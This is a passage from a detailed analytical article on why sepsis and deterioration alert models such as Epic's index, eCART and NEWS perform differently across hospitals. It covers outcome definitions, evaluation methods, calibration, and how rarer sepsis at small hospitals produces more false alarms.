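NEWS does not always beat Epic's index. Edelson and colleagues note that the index appeared to do better in studies at Michigan and Vanderbilt. In *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Clinical Pages* (Steitz, McCoy and colleagues, 2024), two-thirds of the "deteriorations" at Vanderbilt were calls to a rapid response team and only 28% were transfers to intensive care. A high index may have prompted some of those calls, which would inflate its measured accuracy, as can happen with sepsis alerts.

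### Does a simple score travel better?

NEWS could reasonably be expected to hold up better than a more complex model, because it needs only measurements that nurses take everywhere and doesn't rely on hidden patterns learned from one hospital's patients. A model with 97 inputs can make errors wherever staff leave blank a field that the training hospitals filled in.

The Yale figures don't support this. eCART, the most complex of the three, varied least between campuses. Campus F was the hardest test, with only about 2,300 ward stays a year, the oldest patients and the highest rate of transfers to intensive care. All three scores performed worst there, but eCART fell only 0.03 below its overall AUROC, compared with 0.045 for NEWS and 0.08 for Epic's index. Epic's index also ranked patients there slightly less accurately than MEWS, an older and cruder bedside score that it outperformed at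 the other six campuses.

Churpek and colleagues tested eCART at 21 hospitals in three health systems, in Florida, Wisconsin, Connecticut and Rhode Island. Its AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.87 across the systems, while NEWS's ranged from 0.74 to 0.81, and eCART's was higher in all three. The two ranges were almost equally wide, even though the systems were missing different inputs. However, this study also used Yale New Haven patients and had AgileMD people on its team, so it adds less to the Yale comparison than a study of its size normally would. In Michigan's study with Hurley, a complex model called PICTURE beat both NEWS and Epic's index at both hospitals, but the same caution applies because Cummings and colleagues were testing their own university's model.

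Complex models can also perform worse at new hospitals. In *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals*, Sun, Depraetere and colleagues (2022) trained separate neural networks at three German hospitals to predict delirium, sepsis and kidney injury. When they ran each hospital's models on live data from the other two, the average AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.86. Many of the researchers work for a software company whose product trains models locally, so this result favors their product. These models predict different conditions from eCART, but a more important difference may be that each was trained on data from a single hospital, while eCART was trained on data from seven. The variety of the training hospitals may matter more than the number of inputs.

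Simple scores also have problems outside big hospitals. In *The efficacy of twelve early warning systems for potential use*, Le Lagadec, Dwyer and Browne (2020) tested twelve scores at two regional private hospitals in Queensland, Australia. They compared 159 patients who had a severe adverse event with 172 similar patients who did not. The scores' AUROCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.75. *Patient deterioration in regional and rural hospitals* (2021), a follow-up with the same numbers of patients, found that NEWS caught 41% of the deteriorating patients, with 2.4 false alerts for each true one.

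NEWS caught a larger share of cases at the larger of two hospitals. Torvik, Nymo and colleagues found in *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* (2025) that a score of 5 or more flagged 62% of unplanned transfers to intensive care at a 200-bed Norwegian hospital. At Yale New Haven, the same threshold flagged 84% of patients who deteriorated. The studies used different definitions of deterioration and different time windows for a high score, which probably explains some of the gap. The figures still don't support the idea that a simple score performs the same everywhere.

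A score made for local use can also suit a hospital's staff better than one that ranks patients more accurately. *Using workload capacity indicators to evaluate rule-based early warning tools* (van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) compared four simple scores on 683,617 admissions to 11 Australian hospitals. Van der Vegt (2024) had described the hospitals in a talk as four city hospitals and seven regional ones. NEWS2, a revised NEWS, had the best AUROC. But Q-ADDS, the score most public hospitals in Queensland use, had a higher PPV at every alert level and produced fewer alerts.

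A small hospital considering buying a complex model can still use NEWS as an inexpensive comparison, by calculating both scores on the same patients and checking whether the model adds anything. Edelson and colleagues recommend NEWS as the standard comparison for any newer score because it is public and has fixed thresholds.

### When the outcome is a move to intensive care

Death means the same thing at every hospital, but a move to intensive care is a decision. *Protocol describing a systematic review and mixed methods consensus process* points out that this decision depends on the patient's wishes, the clinician's opinion, local rules and whether a bed is free. In Minnesota, the AUROC of Epic's index was 0.87 for death within 12 hours and 0.76 for a move to intensive care. Dying patients may have more abnormal readings, but part of the difference could be that vital signs don't reflect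 how many beds are free.

Hospitals within one system differ in this too. At Yale New Haven, staff moved 1.3% of ward patients to intensive care at one campus and 5.5% at another. Death rates varied much less, from 1.7% to 3.0%. Differences in how sick the patients were must explain some of the variation in transfers, but probably not all of it.

How a study defines "intensive care" can change its results. The Norwegian hospital has a main intensive care unit and an intermediate one that offers fewer kinds of organ support. Of the 264 transfers that Torvik and colleagues analyzed, 227 were to the intermediate unit. If they had counted only the 37 patients who went straight to the main unit, NEWS would have flagged 78% of transfers instead of 62%.

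Uneven decisions about care can also make a model look biased. In Minnesota, Epic's index was less sensitive for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, only 33 of whom deteriorated, than for White patients. Byrd and colleagues suggest that the hospitals may have moved White patients to intensive care sooner than equally sick American Indian patients. If so, a model that correctly gave equally sick patients the same risk would still seem wrong about one group.

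The problem is worst at a hospital with no intensive care unit, which has to send its sickest patients elsewhere and may record them only as discharges to another hospital. Suppose that 20 patients deteriorate there in a year, of whom 16 leave by ambulance for intensive care and 4 die on the ward. A model flags 60 patients, including 9 of the 16 who were transferred and 3 of the 4 who died. Its sensitivity is therefore 60% (12 of 20) and its PPV is 20% (12 of 60). A test that used only the hospital's own records would count just the four deaths, so the same 60 alerts would appear to have a sensitivity of 75% (3 of 4) and a PPV of 5% (3 of 60).

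The Norwegian study shows how these patients can also be left out of research. The hospital's main unit takes patients from five community hospitals, but Torvik and colleagues excluded anyone who arrived from another hospital. That rule makes sense in a study of one hospital's wards, but if all six hospitals applied it, a patient who deteriorated at a community hospital and went to the main unit would not be counted at any of them.

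One remedy is to link the hospitals' records. *Development of a dynamic prediction model for unplanned ICU admission and mortality* used data from 12 public hospitals in Denmark and counted any emergency admission to intensive care within 24 hours of leaving an ordinary ward. Another remedy is to define the outcome by treatment. *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children* (2026) counts a move to intensive care only if the child dies or starts treatment such as a ventilator or drugs to support blood pressure within 12 hours. This leaves out children staff moved as a precaution.

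Both remedies require knowing what happened after the patient left. A small hospital that shares no records with the larger ones around it would have to ask them about each case. It could instead count every emergency transfer as a deterioration, but that would include stable patients who only needed a specialist or a procedure the hospital does not offer.

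## Why can two fair tests of the same alert disagree?

Published AUROCs for version 2 of Epic's sepsis model range from 0.53, barely better than guessing, to 0.94. Both figures come from health systems in the Boston area, and most of the gap is due to the researchers' different choices about what counts as sepsis, whether to judge each hospital stay or each score, and whether to include scores from after treatment had begun. Without knowing these choices, a hospital can't tell what a vendor's accuracy figure means.

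### Three definitions of sepsis

Since no single test confirms sepsis, researchers find cases by applying a set of rules to patients' records. Mass General Brigham ran version 2 in silent mode at its nine hospitals from March to August 2024. Dutta and colleagues checked the scores from those 198,494 visits against three different sets of rules.

Sepsis-3, which Epic used to train the model, requires a suspected infection and failing organs. SEP-1, which US hospitals must use to report the quality of their sepsis care, requires a failing organ and at least two signs of inflammation, such as fever or a fast heart rate. The CDC designed the Adult Sepsis Event to track sepsis nationally. It requires a blood culture, at least four consecutive days of new antibiotics, and evidence of organ failure, such as the start of mechanical ventilation, according to *Prevalence of Antibiotic-Resistant Pathogens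 in Culture-Proven Sepsis*.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Median time from arrival to onset | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| AUROC, one score per visit | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| PPV at a balanced threshold | 11% | 7% | 6% |
| Median warning before onset | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, even though Epic had trained it on Sepsis-3. A likely reason is that SEP-1 consists largely of abnormal vital signs and lab results, which the model also uses as inputs. SEP-1 also puts the onset of sepsis later, when more data is on file. But the PPV was highest under Sepsis-3, which counts nearly two and a half times as many cases. A vendor could accurately quote 0.94 and a skeptic 0.85 for the same model.

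The definition of sepsis may also explain some of the spread in version 1's results. Dutta and colleagues note that one hospital study found an AUROC of 0.83 using diagnosis codes, while the 2021 Michigan study found 0.63 using a definition based on SEP-1.

Even researchers who agree on Sepsis-3 can get different results, because it doesn't fix the hour at which sepsis begins. Onset could be when the organs start to fail, when staff first suspect an infection, or whichever comes first. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* (Cohen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) tested all three with three kinds of model on intensive care records from a Boston hospital. Changing the onset definition changed a model's AUROC by up to 0.06, while changing the model changed it by 0.01 to 0.05. The worst model under the most favorable onset definition scored higher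 than the best model under the least favorable one.

Much of this came from which patients were excluded. Cohen and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in their first four hours in intensive care, and an earlier onset time puts more patients in that group. When they left out the same patients every time, the gap between one model's results at the best and worst onset times shrank from 6 points to 1. So two papers can both report "Sepsis-3" and a four-hour exclusion and still have tested the model on different patients.

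*The future of healthcare‐associated infection surveillance* notes that two of the Adult Sepsis Event's signs of organ failure depend on treatment, which biases the definition toward patients with access to intensive care. A small hospital that transfers its sickest patients before starting those treatments may therefore record fewer cases. The review also puts the definition's sensitivity at 70%, so it misses about three in ten true cases. At Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals, the Adult Sepsis Event found 31 cases and Sepsis-3 found 102, a much wider gap than at the larger hospitals. Patients at the two smaller hospitals may have been less sick, but a small hospital would still want to know which definition its vendor had used.

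### One score per stay, or every score?

A patient who stays for two days gets nearly 200 scores from version 2. Encounter-level evaluation uses only one score per visit, usually the highest before sepsis began. Prediction-level evaluation compares each score with whether sepsis followed within a set number of hours.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) applied both tests to the same patients. The researchers ran version 2 in silent mode at Tufts Medicine, which has one academic and two community hospitals, and analyzed 31,951 hospitalizations from the late summer and fall of 2024. They used the model as Epic ships it, without local retraining, and set the threshold at 25, as Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

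The model had an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one, when it was judged once per stay. When it was judged on every prediction, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

In an invented example, a model scores three patients every four hours and sends an alert when a score is 30 or above. Patient K develops sepsis at hour 24. Patients L and M never do, and L goes home after six hours.

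| Hours since arrival | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K (sepsis at hour 24) | 40 | 10 | 10 | 35 | 30 | 15 |
| L (no sepsis) | 5 | 4 | home | | | |
| M (no sepsis) | 20 | 18 | 25 | 20 | 22 | 16 |

The Tufts team's encounter-level method uses each patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, or over the whole stay if there was no sepsis. That gives K a 30, L a 5 and M a 25. K scores higher than both others, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. K is also the only patient above the threshold, so the PPV is 100%.

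We now count every score. Two of them, K's 30 and 15, came within eight hours of sepsis, and the other 12 did not, which makes 24 pairs. The 30 is higher than ten of the 12 and the 15 is higher than four, so the AUROC is 14/24, or 0.58. Three scores set off an alert, all of them for K, but only one of the three came within eight hours of sepsis, so the PPV is 33%.

The first method used K's scores only from the hours when a high score would count as a success. It excluded two earlier alerts and the reassuring score of 15 that K got four hours before sepsis. Nurses can't pick out those hours in advance because they don't know when sepsis will begin. Patient L's short stay also improved the result, because it gave the model few chances to be wrong. Length of stay matters a lot in real data, since the median stay at Tufts was 4.7 hours for patients without sepsis and 6.8 days for patients with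 it.

Taking the highest score does not always make a model look better, though. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, took models trained on American intensive care patients and tested them on 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin. The highest-score method gave about the same AUROC as judging every hour (0.67). When they cut off the records of patients without sepsis at hours that matched the onset times of patients with it, the highest-score AUROC rose by 0.08. Before the cut, patients without sepsis had been observed for longer, which gave them more scores and therefore a higher top score by chance, so they looked riskier than they were. The direction of the error therefore depends on which group stays longer, and this differs between an emergency department and an intensive care unit.

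Both methods are valid, but they answer different questions. Do and colleagues explain that a PPV per patient concerns whether the patient ever crossed the threshold, while a PPV per alert gives the chance that sepsis will follow a given alert within a certain time. Wong and colleagues suggest that the per-patient PPV is useful for decisions that staff make once per stay, such as adding a patient to a watch list. A hospital needs the per-alert PPV to know how often alerts will interrupt its nurses unnecessarily.

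The Tufts team also simulated muting, in which an alert silences any others for the same patient for eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.53. In the example, K's alert at hour 12 would silence the one at hour 16, and by hour 20 the score has dropped below the threshold. The nurse would get two alerts about K, both too early to count, and the PPV would be zero. This seems a little harsh on the model, since a nurse who heard about K twelve hours before the onset of sepsis has had some warning. But the result does show that a hospital can't assume an accuracy figure from a test without muting will hold once muting is on.

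### Why did other teams get better results per score?

Two studies got AUROCs much higher than 0.62. Wong and colleagues, who also judged version 2 on every score, got between 0.75 and 0.86 for sepsis within four hours. Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours, the same window as at Tufts.

Local training probably doesn't explain the disagreement, even though both of those teams tested models that the hospitals had retrained and Tufts did not. Tufts's use of qSOFA, a cruder bedside score for organ failure than the full one that Wong's team used, probably doesn't either. Either difference should have lowered Tufts's encounter-level result too, but at 0.86 it was in line with the 0.82 to 0.92 that Wong's team found.

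The more likely explanation is how the Tufts researchers handled time. The usual prediction-level test pools all the scores, so it compares a score from one patient's first hour with one from another patient's fifth day. The Tufts team calculated a separate AUROC for each hour of the stay, starting two hours after admission, and averaged them. This method compared each patient only with others who had been in the hospital for the same length of time.

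The Tufts method removes much of the credit that a model can earn easily. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began within the first 12 hours. High scores also came early, as 13.6% of predictions reached the threshold in the first two hours and no more than 2.9% did after that. A pooled test gives a model credit for scoring new arrivals above patients on their fifth day, which requires only knowing how long each patient has been there. The Tufts method does not. It also leaves out sepsis that began in the first two hours, and the four-system study suggests that early cases are the easiest to catch.

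Patients still in the hospital after several hours are also more alike, because most of the healthy ones have gone home. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, about two-thirds of visits ended with the patient leaving the emergency department without being admitted, and almost none of those patients had sepsis by any definition. The encounter-level AUROC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department.

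I expect a pooled calculation on the Tufts scores to give a result much closer to those of the other studies, and running one would settle the question.

The PPVs were nearly the same. Tufts found a PPV of 4% per prediction, and Wong and colleagues found 3% to 5% for sepsis within 12 hours at similar thresholds. A nurse answering every alert would have had about the same experience in all five health systems, despite the different AUROCs.

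At Tufts, version 2 reached an encounter-level AUROC of 0.86 without retraining, which suggests that much of the improvement over version 1 comes from the new model itself. Retraining may still help, because the PPV of 14.5% was near the bottom of the range that Wong's team found at a similar sensitivity (13% to 26%). Tufts is also only one health system, and it isn't a small one.

### Scores from after treatment began

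The remaining choice is when to stop counting the alert's scores. When Kamran and colleagues excluded scores recorded after staff first ordered a test or treatment for sepsis, Version 1 did no better than guessing.

The result depends on which medical order the test uses as the cutoff for counting scores. Version 1's AUROC was 0.61 when Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before staff ordered fluids, and 0.53 when they counted only scores from before staff ordered a blood culture, probably because doctors tend to order a culture when they strongly suspect an infection. The drop persisted when the team compared patients with similar amounts of data, although it was smaller for patients with more data.

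Epic replied that other organizations had studied the same model in different workflows and published good results for patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review. That may be true, but better outcomes don't show that the model detects sepsis before the staff do.

For version 2, Dutta and colleagues conclude that accuracy did not fall significantly when they counted only the scores from before treatment. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their version of Sepsis-3 defines the start of sepsis as the first culture or antibiotic. Dropping later scores therefore removes almost none of the scores from patients with sepsis, so the AUROC could hardly have fallen. The Adult Sepsis Event has the same problem. SEP-1 is the only one of the three definitions in which the onset time doesn't depend on those orders, and the only one under which the AUROC dropped, though only slightly.

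They also tried stopping at the first lactate test. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, but the area under the precision-recall curve (roughly the average PPV) rose from 0.24 to 0.38. The likelier explanation is that this comparison covered a smaller and sicker group of patients, in whom sepsis was more common and harder to pick out. Leakage alone doesn't fit well, because a model that had only lost useful information should get worse on both measures.

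The small drop in the four-system study is more convincing because Wong and colleagues counted sepsis as starting only when a patient met the full Sepsis-3 criteria, so the orders could come before that point.

A test that stops at the onset of Sepsis-3 may still stop too late to be useful. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centers read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and chose when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose to start 7 hours before Sepsis-3 onset. At Emory and MetroHealth, version 2's median warning came less than 7 hours before onset. Clinicians are probably quicker to suspect sepsis in a survey than on a busy shift, so the true gap may be smaller. But some of the warnings counted as early in these studies would have come after a careful doctor had already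 acted.

### What Epic's own figure means

Dutta and colleagues report that Epic measured an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88 for version 2, slightly higher than the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic staff gave Wong's team. Epic used the Sepsis-3 definition, counted one score per visit, and ran the test at the same three health systems that supplied the model's training data. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, the PPV was between 14% and 20%. Neither Dutta's team nor Wong's reports whether Epic excluded scores from after treatment began.

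A small hospital could easily conclude from this that one alert in five to seven will be for a patient with sepsis. If its staff have to respond to every score above the threshold, the results from Tufts and the four health systems suggest the rate will be closer to one in 20 to 30. Neither figure can be calculated from the other alone, because the conversion depends on how long patients stay and how often their scores cross the threshold.

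The hospital can ask the vendor for the second figure, though. The request should specify the definition of sepsis, the number of hours within which an alert counts as correct, the muting period the hospital plans to use, and the first staff order that ends the measurement period. The vendor needs only stored scores and the times of staff orders to calculate the figure, so no new study is required.

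## How does a small hospital's patient mix change an alert's performance?

The most direct evidence comes from Mass General Brigham, where Dutta and colleagues broke down their results for version 2 of Epic's sepsis model by type of hospital. The model ranked patients about equally well at academic, community and critical access hospitals. Its alerts would still have been wrong more often at the two critical access hospitals, because so few of the patients there had sepsis. These are the results under the Sepsis-3 definition:

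| | Academic (2 hospitals) | Community (5 hospitals) | Critical access (2 hospitals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 85,513 | 101,766 | 11,215 |
| Visits with sepsis | 3.9% | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

The area under the precision-recall curve is roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity. That average was 12% at the critical access hospitals, about half the average at the academic centers.

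Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 at any hospital, but an area under the precision-recall curve equal to the share of patients who have the condition. The model's area under the precision-recall curve was about 6 times that of guessing at the academic centers, 10 times at the community hospitals and 13 times at the critical access hospitals. So the model arguably performed best at the smallest hospitals, even though an alert there would have been the least likely to be correct.

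The results are similar under the other two definitions of sepsis. The critical access hospitals had the highest AUROC of the three groups under both SEP-1 (0.97) and the Adult Sepsis Event (0.89), but the smallest area under the precision-recall curve (0.10 and 0.03). They had at most 102 sepsis cases, so small differences in their AUROC mean very little.

Alerts aren't always less precise where sepsis is rarer. Under SEP-1, sepsis was slightly rarer at the community hospitals than at the academic centers (1.1% of visits against 1.4%), but the area under the curve was larger (0.20 against 0.14). The critical access hospitals had so much less sepsis that even very good ranking could not make up for it.

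### Why rare sepsis means more false alarms

PPV depends on sensitivity, specificity and incidence, which here means the share of visits that involve sepsis. Correct alerts make up a share of all visits equal to sensitivity × incidence. False alerts make up a share equal to (1 − specificity) × (1 − incidence). PPV is the correct alerts divided by all alerts:

PPV = (sensitivity × incidence) ÷ [(sensitivity × incidence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − incidence)]

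Suppose that a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 80% at every hospital, and that sepsis is as common as it was in the three groups above. In 10,000 visits, this would happen:

| | Academic (3.9%) | Community (2.3%) | Critical access (0.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 390 | 230 | 90 |
| Correct alerts | 312 | 184 | 72 |
| False alerts | 1,922 | 1,954 | 1,982 |
| PPV | 14% | 8.6% | 3.5% |
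| False alerts per correct one | 6 | 11 | 28 |

The total number of alerts hardly changes, because most alerts are for patients without sepsis, who are the vast majority at every hospital. The critical access hospitals would therefore have almost as many alerts to review per visit as the academic centers, but would find less than a quarter as many cases. The two critical access hospitals each averaged about 33 visits a day. At these rates, each would get about seven alerts a day, and fewer than two a week would be for a patient with sepsis.

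The invented 80% figures are close to the real ones. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity across all nine hospitals, the model flagged 82% of sepsis cases and 19% of visits without sepsis, for a PPV of 11%. If those rates held at the critical access hospitals, the PPV there would be just under 4%.

A hospital can raise its threshold to reduce false alarms, but this lowers sensitivity as it raises specificity, so the alert misses more cases. To get from a PPV of 3.5% back to 14% at the same sensitivity, the critical access hospital in the example would need a specificity of about 95.5%. Dutta and colleagues also found that the model's PPV never passed 50%, even at scores that very few patients reached.

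### Accuracy at nine hospitals in one network

The Mass General Brigham results suggest that AUROC barely depends on hospital type, but a larger study of version 1 found that it varies and that hospitals with sicker patients had worse results.

In *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance* (2023), Lyons, Hofford and colleagues tested the model on more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022 at nine hospitals in one network. The model was less accurate at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. According to the University of Michigan's summary, the researchers thought that sepsis might be hard to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. They suggested that sepsis models "may be most useful at lower-acuity hospitals", where patients are less severely ill.

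*Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, a preprint by Valan, Prakash and colleagues on their work at Summa Health, states that Lyons and colleagues found worse AUROCs at hospitals with less sepsis. This appears to be a mistake, since the university's summary directly quotes the researchers saying the opposite.

Nine hospitals are too few to separate the three factors. A hospital that treats a lot of cancer probably also gets more patients with several illnesses and more sepsis, so any one of these could explain the pattern. The study period also covers the worst of the Covid-19 pandemic, when wards held many patients with a serious infection that was not in the model's training data. The finding is still plausible, because researchers see the same pattern when they compare groups of patients within one health system.

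### Why less complicated patients are easier to rank

A model can easily rank a patient with sepsis above one with a sprained ankle, but it is much harder to rank that patient above one with heart failure, a fast pulse and low blood pressure.

Dutta and colleagues' results by triage level show how large the effect can be. When a patient arrives at the emergency department, a nurse assigns a triage level based on how urgently the patient needs care.

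| Triage level | Visits | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 1,245 | 18.2% | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Emergent | 53,647 | 5.0% | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Urgent | 96,182 | 1.8% | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Less urgent | 25,534 | 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.04 |

As the patients get healthier, the AUROC rises and the average PPV falls. A hospital whose emergency department sees mostly minor problems will resemble the bottom rows. The AUROC also depends on where in the hospital the patient is. When the team judged every score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They attribute the decline to patients being more alike. Nearly everyone in intensive care has abnormal readings and a raised risk of sepsis, so the model has less to distinguish them by.

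The measurements that distinguish patients with sepsis can differ between departments of the same hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (Borges-Sa, Macias-Fassio and colleagues, 2026) compared 61 measurements between patients with and without sepsis in nine departments of a hospital in Palma de Mallorca, Spain. In the emergency department, 58 of the 61 differed significantly. In intensive care, only 23 did, and heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure were not among them. Part of that gap may reflect how many cases each department had, since differences are harder to detect in a small sample.

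In the cancer department, white blood cell counts did not distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it, plausibly because chemotherapy also changes these counts. This might help explain why version 1 did worse at hospitals with more cancer patients.

The team's own model, BIAlert, had an AUROC of 0.975 in the emergency department, 0.945 on surgical wards, 0.880 on other medical wards and 0.857 in critical care. NEWS, a simple bedside score, fell from 0.79 in the emergency department to 0.46 in critical care, which is no better than guessing. The researchers used data from the 48 hours before specialists confirmed each case, so these figures measure how well the models recognized sepsis around the time of diagnosis, not how accurately they gave early warning. All the patients came from one hospital, so differences between hospitals can't explain the decline.

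A model's AUROC can differ between hospitals even when its predicted risks are exactly right everywhere. In the invented example below, a model sorts patients at two hospitals into three groups, and each group's risk of sepsis is the same at both hospitals.

| Group | Risk of sepsis | Small hospital: visits | Small hospital: sepsis cases | Referral hospital: visits | Referral hospital: sepsis cases |
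|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% | 9,000 | 9 | 4,000 | 4 |
| Medium | 5% | 800 | 40 | 4,000 | 200 |
| High | 20% | 200 | 40 | 2,000 | 400 |
| Total | | 10,000 | 89 | 10,000 | 604 |

If we count ties as half, the AUROC is 0.92 at the small hospital and 0.82 at the referral hospital. The model is equally good at both. The AUROC is higher at the small hospital because it has far more low-risk patients, and nearly every patient with sepsis scores higher than they do.

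### Why calibration usually breaks before ranking

If something such as better care or less infection in the area lowers every patient's risk at a new hospital, a model can still rank patients correctly while overstating each patient's risk. EuroSCORE, the heart surgery model, failed in this way over time.

Suppose a sepsis model is well calibrated at a hospital where 3.9% of visits involve sepsis, and it gives a patient a 20% risk, which is odds of 0.25 (20% divided by 80%). The overall odds of sepsis are 0.0406 at this hospital and 0.0091 at one where 0.9% of visits involve it. If sepsis produces the same signs at both, a patient with identical readings at the second hospital has odds of 0.25 × 0.0091 ÷ 0.0406 = 0.056, or a risk of 5.3%. The model would still give 20%, almost four times the patient's actual risk.

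Every patient's odds shrink by the same factor, so patients' ranking by risk and the AUROC don't change. The calibration slope also stays at its ideal value of 1, but the intercept falls from 0 to about −1.5.

This order of failure is common but not universal. Van Amsterdam (2024) argues in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that the order depends on whether a model predicts an outcome from its causes or from its effects.

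In diagnosis, the disease causes the signs that the model uses. For example, a stroke causes the damage that appears on a brain scan. If strokes are less common at a new hospital but look the same on a scan, the distribution of scores stays the same among patients with a stroke and among patients without one. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC depend only on those two distributions, so they stay the same too. But the model's predicted risks are now too high, because they still reflect the higher stroke rate at the original hospital.

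In prognosis, the model's inputs help cause the outcome, as age and diabetes do for a heart attack in the next ten years. If a new clinic has younger patients but age affects risk the same way there, the probability of the outcome given the inputs, P(Y|X), is unchanged. A perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated, but its AUROC can rise or fall with the spread of risk among the patients. The invented example with three groups works this way.

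Van Amsterdam tested the theory using 1,170 published tests of 342 heart disease models. The change in AUROC between the original study and the later test varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts. However, only 16 of the tests involved diagnostic models. The data also included no measure of calibration, so the prediction about calibration remains untested.

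A sepsis alert uses both effects of infection, such as fever, and factors that make infection more likely, such as old age and chronic illness. We should therefore expect both its ranking and its calibration to change at a new hospital. Van Amsterdam advises that any model using effects as inputs will probably need recalibration at each new site. The theory also implies that if a model's AUROC and calibration are both unchanged across a vendor's test sites, those sites probably had similar patients, so the results are weak evidence about a hospital with different patients.

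### What happened when models moved between intensive care units

In *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) measured both kinds of failure in real patients, using records of intensive care stays in 2014 and 2015 from hospitals across the United States. For each of the ten hospitals with the most stays, they trained a simple model to predict death in hospital from 14 items recorded in the first 24 hours, including age, vital signs and lab results. They tested each model at the other nine hospitals.

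The models ranked patients by risk nearly as well at new hospitals as at their home hospitals. The median AUROC at a new hospital was 0.80, typically 0.018 lower than at home. Calibration was worse, with a median slope of 0.85 and more than three-quarters of the tests below the ideal of 1. Some of this miscalibration was already present at the home hospital, since the slope typically dropped by only 0.074 at a new one. Each model was trained on about 1,500 stays, few of which ended in death, and models trained on so little data tend to make predictions that are too extreme.

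Performance dropped especially sharply when models from one hospital were used at the others, typically by 0.087 in AUROC and 0.31 in slope. That hospital had the most stays but a much lower death rate than the others, and its many patients did not make up for their unusual mix.

Pooling hospitals into four regions helped. When the researchers moved models between regions, the median slope rose to 0.97 and the typical drop in AUROC almost disappeared. But each regional model also had about three times as much training data, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the variety of hospitals.

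Singh and colleagues also compared the share of deaths the model missed among Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, taken as one group, with the share it missed among all other patients. The typical gap between hospitals was about nine percentage points, sometimes against minority patients and sometimes in their favor. Neither the AUROC nor the calibration slope predicted where the gap would be large.

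The ten hospitals in these tests each had at least 1,631 intensive care stays, so the tests don't cover small hospitals. They show how much results can vary even between large hospitals in the same remote care program.

### How a borrowed threshold misfires

A small hospital that copies a large hospital's alert threshold can get very different results depending on why sepsis is rarer among its patients.

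If sepsis looks the same at both hospitals but is less common at the small one, the copied threshold will catch the same share of cases and PPV will fall, as it did from 14% to 3.5% in the earlier example. If the small hospital's patients are instead healthier in ways the model can measure, PPV can stay the same while the alert catches a smaller share of cases. In the example with three groups, an alert for everyone in the high-risk group has a PPV of 20% at both hospitals. It catches 66% of the sepsis cases at the referral hospital but only 45% at the small one, where a larger share of cases are among patients who looked less sick.

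So the same threshold can produce too many false alarms or too many missed cases. A hospital will usually get some of both, and staff can't detect the missed cases by counting alerts alone.

The preprint of the Summa study shows the choice a small site faces. Two of the study's four emergency departments, Akron and Barberton, are attached to hospitals. The other two, Green and Wadsworth, are freestanding and much smaller.

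| | Akron | Barberton | Green | Wadsworth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits in two years | 121,131 | 48,244 | 22,893 | 12,737 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| PPV, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 24% | 23% | 16% | 20% |
| Sensitivity, with the threshold set for a PPV of 20% | 76% | 71% | 27% | 61% |

Green had the best AUROC of the four sites, but its alerts were the least precise, probably because sepsis was rarer there. If Summa's managers had wanted one alert in five to be correct at every site (a PPV of 20%), they would have caught about three-quarters of the cases in Akron and about a quarter in Green. Accepting a PPV of 16% in Green would have more than doubled the cases caught there. That tradeoff seems worthwhile, and a manager who required the same PPV at every site would have missed it.

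A single threshold may not suit all patients, even at one hospital. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9 for all visits and 18 for patients admitted from the emergency department.

### Are small hospitals an easier setting for sepsis models?

An alert may well rank patients by sepsis risk more accurately at small hospitals. Version 1 did better at hospitals with less sepsis and fewer complicated patients, and in Wong and colleagues' study, version 2 did better at the systems that weren't purely referral centers. Sepsis Watch kept a high AUROC at two standalone emergency departments. This makes sense because people with sepsis at a small hospital mostly caught the infection at home, which makes their sepsis easier to predict, and most of the other patients are much less sick.

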